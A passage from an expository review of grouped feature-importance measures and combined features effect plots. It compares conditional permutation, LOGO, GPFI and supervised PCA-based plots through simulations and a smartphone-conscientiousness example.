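Au and colleagues left out conditional permutation scores, which measure what a feature adds to all the others, because they considered them hard to compare with the other scores. This reason is not convincing, because leave-one-group-out (LOGO) importance, which they include, measures much the same thing. Ewald and colleagues proved for single features that a nonzero conditional score implies an association with the target given all the other features. A nonzero leave-one-out score implies the same, but only if the models are optimal. A better reason for caution is that conditional scores need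 a second model of how the features depend on one another, and its errors carry over into the scores.

Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) developed a conditional score for groups in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*. They train a random forest to predict a group's features from all the other groups. The difference between the actual and predicted values is the part of the group that the other groups can't predict. They shuffle only this part between rows, add it back to the predictions, and measure how much the main model's loss rises. Dividing the average rise by its standard deviation gives a test statistic and a p-value, which Au's scores lack.

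In the simulation with U and V, groups 1 and 2 predict each other almost perfectly, so the procedure has almost nothing left to shuffle in either and both score about 0. Nothing predicts group 3, so it shuffles all of V and group 3 scores 2, the same as its GPFI. LOGO gives a similar pattern, with scores of 0, 0 and 1, but it requires retraining the main model. Both methods share the weakness of making each copy of U look dispensable.

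Chamma's team tested their method on 1,000 rows with ten groups of five features. The correlation between features was 0.8 within groups and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between groups. The target was a weighted sum of one feature from each of the first five groups, plus noise, so the other five groups had no effect of their own. Over 100 runs, the team measured how well each method ranked the first five groups above the rest. For methods with p-values, they also measured how often a group without an effect was wrongly found significant at the 5% level.

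| Method | Ranking of the groups | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation, neural network | Among the best throughout | About 5%, as intended |
| Conditional permutation, random forest | Among the best throughout | Above 5% at strong correlation |
| Ordinary permutation, neural network | Among the best throughout | Well above 5% at strong correlation |
| GPFI and LOGO, random forest | Among the best throughout | No p-values |
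| GOPFI and LOGI, random forest | Worse as correlation rises | No p-values |
| Separate linear model for each group | Worst | Not controlled |

These results support part of the advice from Au and colleagues. LOGO and GPFI both ranked the groups well despite strong correlation, so the permutation score, GPFI, may be enough for a ranking and takes less computation. Ordinary permutation became unreliable when Chamma and colleagues used it to decide whether a group mattered. They separately tested a grouped Shapley score, whose ranking measure (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from about 0.95 to 0.76 under strong correlation.

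LOGI did poorly because of how the test was designed. A group with no effect of its own can still predict the target if it correlates with groups that do have one, and LOGI correctly scores it as predictive. This matters for the sequential search, which chooses its first group by LOGI and never removes a group. When groups are strongly correlated, the search could start with one that later additions make redundant.

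Chamma's team also predicted the age of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, from 16 groups of brain measurements and social data. Lifestyle and education were among the most significant groups, even after accounting for the brain scans. When the team removed the groups that were not significant, the model predicted about as well, with an average error of 2.9 years. The team warns that neural networks may overfit small datasets, and that the method may work poorly if the important features are scattered across all the groups.

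### Software and confidence intervals

The R package *xplainfi*, which Bischl and Casalicchio developed with three colleagues and described in March 2026, includes conditional scores as well as the older ones. Users can define groups for permutation importance, conditional importance, and scores that refit the model without a group or with only that group, so the package covers GPFI, LOGO and LOGI. They can also define groups for relative importance, which shuffles features while preserving their relation to a set of features the user chooses. The paper describes no grouping option for Shapley scores, so the package has no direct counterpart to GSI.

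In one of its examples, the target is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and a feature x₂ has no effect on the target but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. In a random forest, x₂ had an ordinary permutation score of 0.152 but a conditional score of 0.004 (p = 0.11). Users can generate the replacement values for the conditional score with a fast method that assumes normally distributed features or with slower methods that also handle categories.

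The package also computes confidence intervals that correct for the overlap between training sets. Repeated splits of one dataset share most of their rows, so their results are not independent and ordinary intervals are too narrow. The correction widens the intervals, but it assumes normally distributed scores, and researchers have tested it mainly for permutation importance.

If the published standard deviations for the smartphone scores describe variation across ten folds, the correction gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.11 for the LOGI of app usage and roughly 0.023 to 0.033 for its GPFI. The fitted forests clearly rely on app usage, but it is unclear from these data whether a forest trained on app usage alone predicts conscientiousness better than predicting the mean.

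### Groups in additive models

In a generalized additive model, a group score needs no shuffling or retraining. The model adds up one curve per feature, so a group's contribution to a prediction is the sum of its features' curves. Bosschieter and colleagues take the absolute value of this sum for each row and average over the data. Users can define groups after training, and the groups may overlap. In the team's tests, the calculation was about ten times faster than grouped permutation.

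A group's score cannot exceed the sum of its features' scores, and it can be much lower if their effects cancel. In one simulation, two highly correlated features pushed the prediction in opposite directions, and the pair scored less than either feature alone. Useless features add almost nothing to a group's score because their curves are nearly flat, so the score doesn't need to be divided by group size.

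Correlation between groups remains a problem. In the simulation with U and V, all three groups would get the same score if an additive model split U evenly between its two copies, as they do with GPFI. The score also doesn't use the target, so it measures how much a group changes the predictions, not whether it makes them more accurate.

Bosschieter's team tried the method on 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents, predicting a measure of depressive symptoms from nine groups of features. The most important group was life events and trauma, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Grouped permutation gave the same top two groups but ranked neuropsychological tests fifth instead of third. A model trained on the top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine, even though the other six had clearly nonzero scores.

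## How can one plot show the effect of a whole group?

An importance score measures how much a group improves the predictions, but not in which direction it moves them. App usage ranked first for predicting conscientiousness, yet none of the five scores shows whether heavy app users receive higher or lower predictions. Partial dependence shows this as a curve for one feature and a surface for two, but three features would need a four-dimensional plot. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. The model has to predict the whole dataset at each grid point, and with 20 values per feature, there are 20 points for one feature, 400 for two and 8,000 for three.

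Au and colleagues introduced the combined features effect plot (CFEP), which averages predictions as a partial dependence plot does, but puts a weighted sum of several features from the group on the horizontal axis instead of a single feature.

### Building the plot

The procedure has five steps:

1. Reduce the group to a weighted sum of a few of its features. The weights are called loadings.
2. Take one observation and copy its values for those few features into every row of the dataset. All other features keep their own values.
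3. Let the model predict every row, and average the predictions.
4. Draw a point with the observation's weighted sum as its horizontal position and the average prediction as its height.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every observation.

If S is the set of features with non-zero loadings and g is the weighted sum, observation i has the coordinates

x = g(features S in row i)

y = (1/n) Σⱼ f(features S as in row i, all other features as in row j)

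Au and colleagues illustrate this with six observations and a group of three features whose loadings are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The first observation has the values 1, −1 and 2, so its horizontal position is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.7. With these three values copied into all six rows, the model predicts 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.5, so the first point is at (0.7, 0.5).

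The result is a cloud of points rather than a curve, because different feature values can give the same weighted sum but different predictions. Suppose the axis shows x₁ + x₂ and the model predicts 2x₁ + x₂. The observations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at 1 on the axis, but their heights are 2 and 1. If the model predicted 3(x₁ + x₂), both heights would be 3 and all the points would fall on a line.

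Vertical scatter therefore shows how much the model's response to these features depends on something other than their weighted sum. It doesn't reflect noise in the target or differences between people, because the averaging in step 3 has removed both. A wide cloud means the weighted sum is a poor summary of that response.

In the 2021 preprint, step 2 copied the values of the whole group, including features with a loading of zero. An observation's height therefore didn't depend on which weighted sum was on the axis, and features missing from the axis added to the scatter. The published version copies only the values of the features on the axis, so the heights reflect those features alone. The drawback is that closely related features in the same group no longer move together.

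### Finding the weights

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to reduce many features to a few weighted sums, called principal components. It chooses the weights, called loadings, so that the first component varies as much as possible between rows, with the squared loadings adding up to 1. Each further component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. PCA doesn't use the target, so a component can vary a lot and still be useless for prediction.

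Barshan, Ghodsi and colleagues (2010) developed a supervised version that looks for weighted sums that depend strongly on the target. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Two variables are independent if no bounded continuous function of one correlates with any such function of the other, and the HSIC checks a whole family of functions at once by comparing similarities between rows:

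HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K is a table of how similar each pair of rows is in the weighted sum, and L is a table of how similar each pair is in the target. H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. Supervised PCA measures similarity in K by multiplying the two rows' weighted sums, zᵢ and zⱼ. Apart from the constant, the formula then becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢ − z̄)(zⱼ − z̄) × l(yᵢ, yⱼ)

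where z̄ is the average weighted sum and l is the similarity of two targets. The total is large when rows with similar targets have weighted sums on the same side of the average. If l is 1 for a row compared with itself and 0 otherwise, only the squares (zᵢ − z̄)² remain, and the method becomes ordinary PCA.

Supervised PCA usually gives every feature some weight, which makes the axis hard to interpret. *Sparse supervised principal component analysis (SSPCA) for dimension reduction and variable selection* (Sharifzadeh, Ghodsi and colleagues) adds an L1 penalty, which limits the sum of the absolute loadings to a constant c. A small c forces many loadings to exactly zero. Au and colleagues suggest choosing c by cross-validation, or setting it low when the aim is description.

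The user must also choose the similarity function l, or kernel. For a yes/no target coded as 1 and −1, the product of the two values is enough. For a numerical target, the product detects only linear relationships, so Au and colleagues recommend the radial kernel, exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²/2σ²), with 2σ² set to the median squared difference between targets. If 2σ² is far too small, each row resembles only itself and the method becomes ordinary PCA, while if it is far too large, all rows look alike and the target has no influence.

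Even with a good kernel for the target, the method can reliably find a weighted sum of features only if the sum's average changes with the target, because K is linear in the features. Suppose the weighted sum z is symmetric around zero and y = z². Rows with y = 4 then have z = 2 or z = −2 equally often, and z likewise averages zero at every other value of y. The HSIC with this K therefore approaches zero as the sample grows, even though z determines y.

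### Two related plots

Seedorff and Brown (2021) had already combined PCA with partial dependence in *totalvis*. Their method computes the principal components of all the features and varies one component over a grid of values, 50 by default. For each value, it sets the component to that value in every row, leaves the other components unchanged, converts the components back into features and averages the model's predictions to get one point on a curve.

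Au and colleagues object that PCA ignores the target, that a component usually involves all the features, and that converting back can produce impossible values, such as fractions for counts. The preprint's further claim that the CFEP takes less computation is doubtful. For the 624 participants in the smartphone study, totalvis would need 50 × 624 = 31,200 predictions per component, while a CFEP would need 624² = 389,376. The preprint's version reuses its predictions for every component, so it would take less computation than totalvis for 13 or more components. The published version has to recompute the predictions for each component.

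Seedorff and Brown recognised that a principal component can hide the features' effects because it ignores the target. They simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a target equal to x₁ − x₂ plus noise. Increasing the first principal component raises both features together, so their effects cancel and the curve stays near zero. The software has a diagnostic plot that reveals such cases by changing one feature at a time. In this example, it showed that the two features move the prediction in opposite directions.

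Supervised reduction works better on this example. The covariances of the two features with the target are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. With the product kernel, the loadings are proportional to these covariances, so they are about 0.71 and −0.71. The axis of a CFEP would then show the difference between the features, and an accurate model's predictions would rise steadily along it.

*Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) proposed a more general approach in the same month as Au's preprint. For any reversible transformation T of the features, such as PCA, one can treat f(T⁻¹(w)) as a model of the transformed features w and interpret it with the usual tools, without retraining. Users can run PCA separately within each group or choose their own path, such as the average of a set of correlated features.

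Brenning applied this to a random forest that detects rock glaciers, which are masses of creeping ice and debris, at 1,000 locations in the Chilean Andes. Six features described the terrain and 40 described the texture of satellite images. Two components captured 72.2% of the variation in the texture features. The first was roughly the average of those features and measured how striped the surface looked. The model predicted a higher probability of a rock glacier where this component was higher. The second was high where the stripes had no coherent, repeated pattern, and the model predicted rock glaciers less often in those places. PCA worked well here because experts could interpret both components, even though all 40 texture features contributed.

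### Supervised and unsupervised reduction in simulations

Au and colleagues compared three plots: a CFEP with sparse supervised PCA, a CFEP with sparse PCA that ignores the target, and totalvis. They ran two simulations, each with 100 samples of 500 observations, and fitted a random forest of 2,000 trees to every sample.

In the one-factor simulation, 50 features follow a shared variable, the first ten closely and each later set of ten more loosely. The target is a factor Z plus noise:

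Z = X₅ − 2X₈ − 4X₂₅ + 8X₄₇ + 4X₄₉

X₄₇ has the largest weight but is one of the ten features with the weakest correlations. This is a hard case for PCA, which gives more weight to features that vary together. Sparse PCA put its weight on the highly correlated features, and the average trend in its CFEP was flat. Sparse supervised PCA gave more weight to the features that matter, and its average trend was close to the true one.

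The mean squared error between Z and the estimated weighted sum was 0.7 with supervision and 1.9 without. Au and colleagues don't give the scale, but Z has a variance of about 60, so they must have rescaled the variables. If they gave both a variance of 1, the error equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. The supervised sum would then correlate with Z at about 0.65, and the unsupervised one at about 0.05. Supervision helps, but it recovers the factor only partly.

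The trend lines are a weaker test than they appear. The team drew them by regressing the CFEP's heights on the true Z rather than on the estimated weighted sum. The heights depend on which features have non-zero loadings but not on their size or sign, so the trend lines don't test whether the size and sign are estimated correctly. A user with real data doesn't know Z and sees only the estimated axis.

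The two-factor simulation has two independent sets of 20 features. The factor Z₁ combines four features from the first set, Z₂ combines two from the second, and the target is Z₁ + Z₂² plus noise. With supervision, the average trend for Z₁ matched the true line almost perfectly, while without it the trend rose only slightly. Au and colleagues report that supervision had a similar advantage for the U-shaped effect of Z₂.

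The result for Z₂ is surprising because Z₂ is symmetric around zero and so falls into the gap described above. One possible explanation is that the HSIC formula also compares each row with itself. After centring, these self-comparisons give extra weight to rows with unusual targets, and many of those rows have extreme values of Z₂. Their relative contribution shrinks as the sample grows, so the result may not hold for larger datasets.

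### Were the totalvis curves misleading?

Almost half of the totalvis curves sloped downwards in the one-factor simulation, as did most of the curves for the first component in the two-factor simulation. Au and colleagues call these results misleading because the true effects are positive. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because reversing all its loadings leaves its variance unchanged. The reversal also flips the curve left to right. A totalvis plot has arrows showing the direction of the main features' loadings, and the software also prints a table of the loadings. A reader who sees a falling curve and negative loadings can correctly conclude that the prediction rises with the features.

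This probably explains the two-factor result. The first component should roughly follow the variable shared by the first set of features. A hand calculation from the published design gives a correlation of about 0.55 between that variable and Z₁, so the curve should rise if the loadings are positive and fall if they are negative.

The one-factor result has a different cause. By the same calculation, the correlation between the shared variable and Z is only about −0.07, so there is almost no trend along the first component, whatever its sign. The nearly flat curve correctly describes how the model responds in that direction, but the direction is of little interest, which supports Au's case for supervision better than the reversed slopes do.

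The loadings in supervised PCA also have an arbitrary sign. This wasn't visible in the simulations because they regressed on the true Z, but anyone reading a CFEP needs to check the loadings as well as the plot.

### The smartphone plots

Au and colleagues drew four combined features effect plots (CFEPs) for the random forest that predicts conscientiousness. Two show different components of the app usage group, and the other two show overall phone usage and music.

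| Plot | Main features and their loadings | Pattern | Approximate range of average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather apps | Different weather apps used per day: all days 0.71, weekdays 0.55, weekends 0.42 | Rises | −0.09 to −0.06 |
| Number of apps | Different apps used per day: all days 0.72, weekdays 0.69 | Changes direction | −0.085 to −0.070 |
| Overall phone usage | Variation in the time between events 0.77, duration of use 0.64 | Falls | −0.11 to −0.06 |
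| Music | Time in music apps 0.71, number of songs 0.70 | Falls | −0.087 to −0.082 |

The team suggests that conscientious people check the weather because they like to be prepared. They present the plots as a source of hypotheses for later research, which is appropriate because the effects are tiny. The null model's error of about 0.56 implies that conscientiousness scores have a standard deviation of about 0.75. The effect in the weather plot spans about 4% of that standard deviation, compared with about 7% for overall phone usage and less than 1% for music. Each panel has its own vertical scale, so the music effect looks as large as the others.

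The weather plot also shows that one CFEP may cover only a small part of a group. It describes four closely related features from the app usage group, three of which count different weather apps. Showing the number of apps required another plot, and neither plot covers the rest of the group.

### Limits and later work

The axis of a CFEP is computed from the data, without using the model. Sparse supervised PCA finds features related to the target, but the model may rely on others. In that case the plot is flat or scattered, even if the group strongly affects the predictions. Giving the reduction method the model's predictions instead of the target could fix this. The procedure lets users change the reduction step in this way, but Au and colleagues did not test it.

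Correlated features cause problems for the CFEP, as they do for ordinary partial dependence. The features on the axis keep realistic combinations of values because they come from a real observation, but the other features in each row stay unchanged. Copying one person's weather app use into every row can create a participant who uses more weather apps than apps in total. The L1 penalty makes such rows more likely because it tends to keep some features from a correlated set and drop the rest. The preprint's version avoids unrealistic combinations within a group, but not between groups.

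Categorical features need a different reduction method, because a weighted sum of category labels has no meaning. Au and colleagues leave the choice of method to the user and test only numerical features.

Later work has developed the methods behind the CFEP more than the plot itself. *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (2024) uses the HSIC and supervision to find several sets of components at once, which might suit groups that one weighted sum cannot summarise. *Effector* (2024), a Python package for effect plots, offers five methods, including partial dependence, but not the CFEP. It focuses on splitting the data into regions where a feature's effect is more uniform, as did Herbinger's work after the paper on groups.
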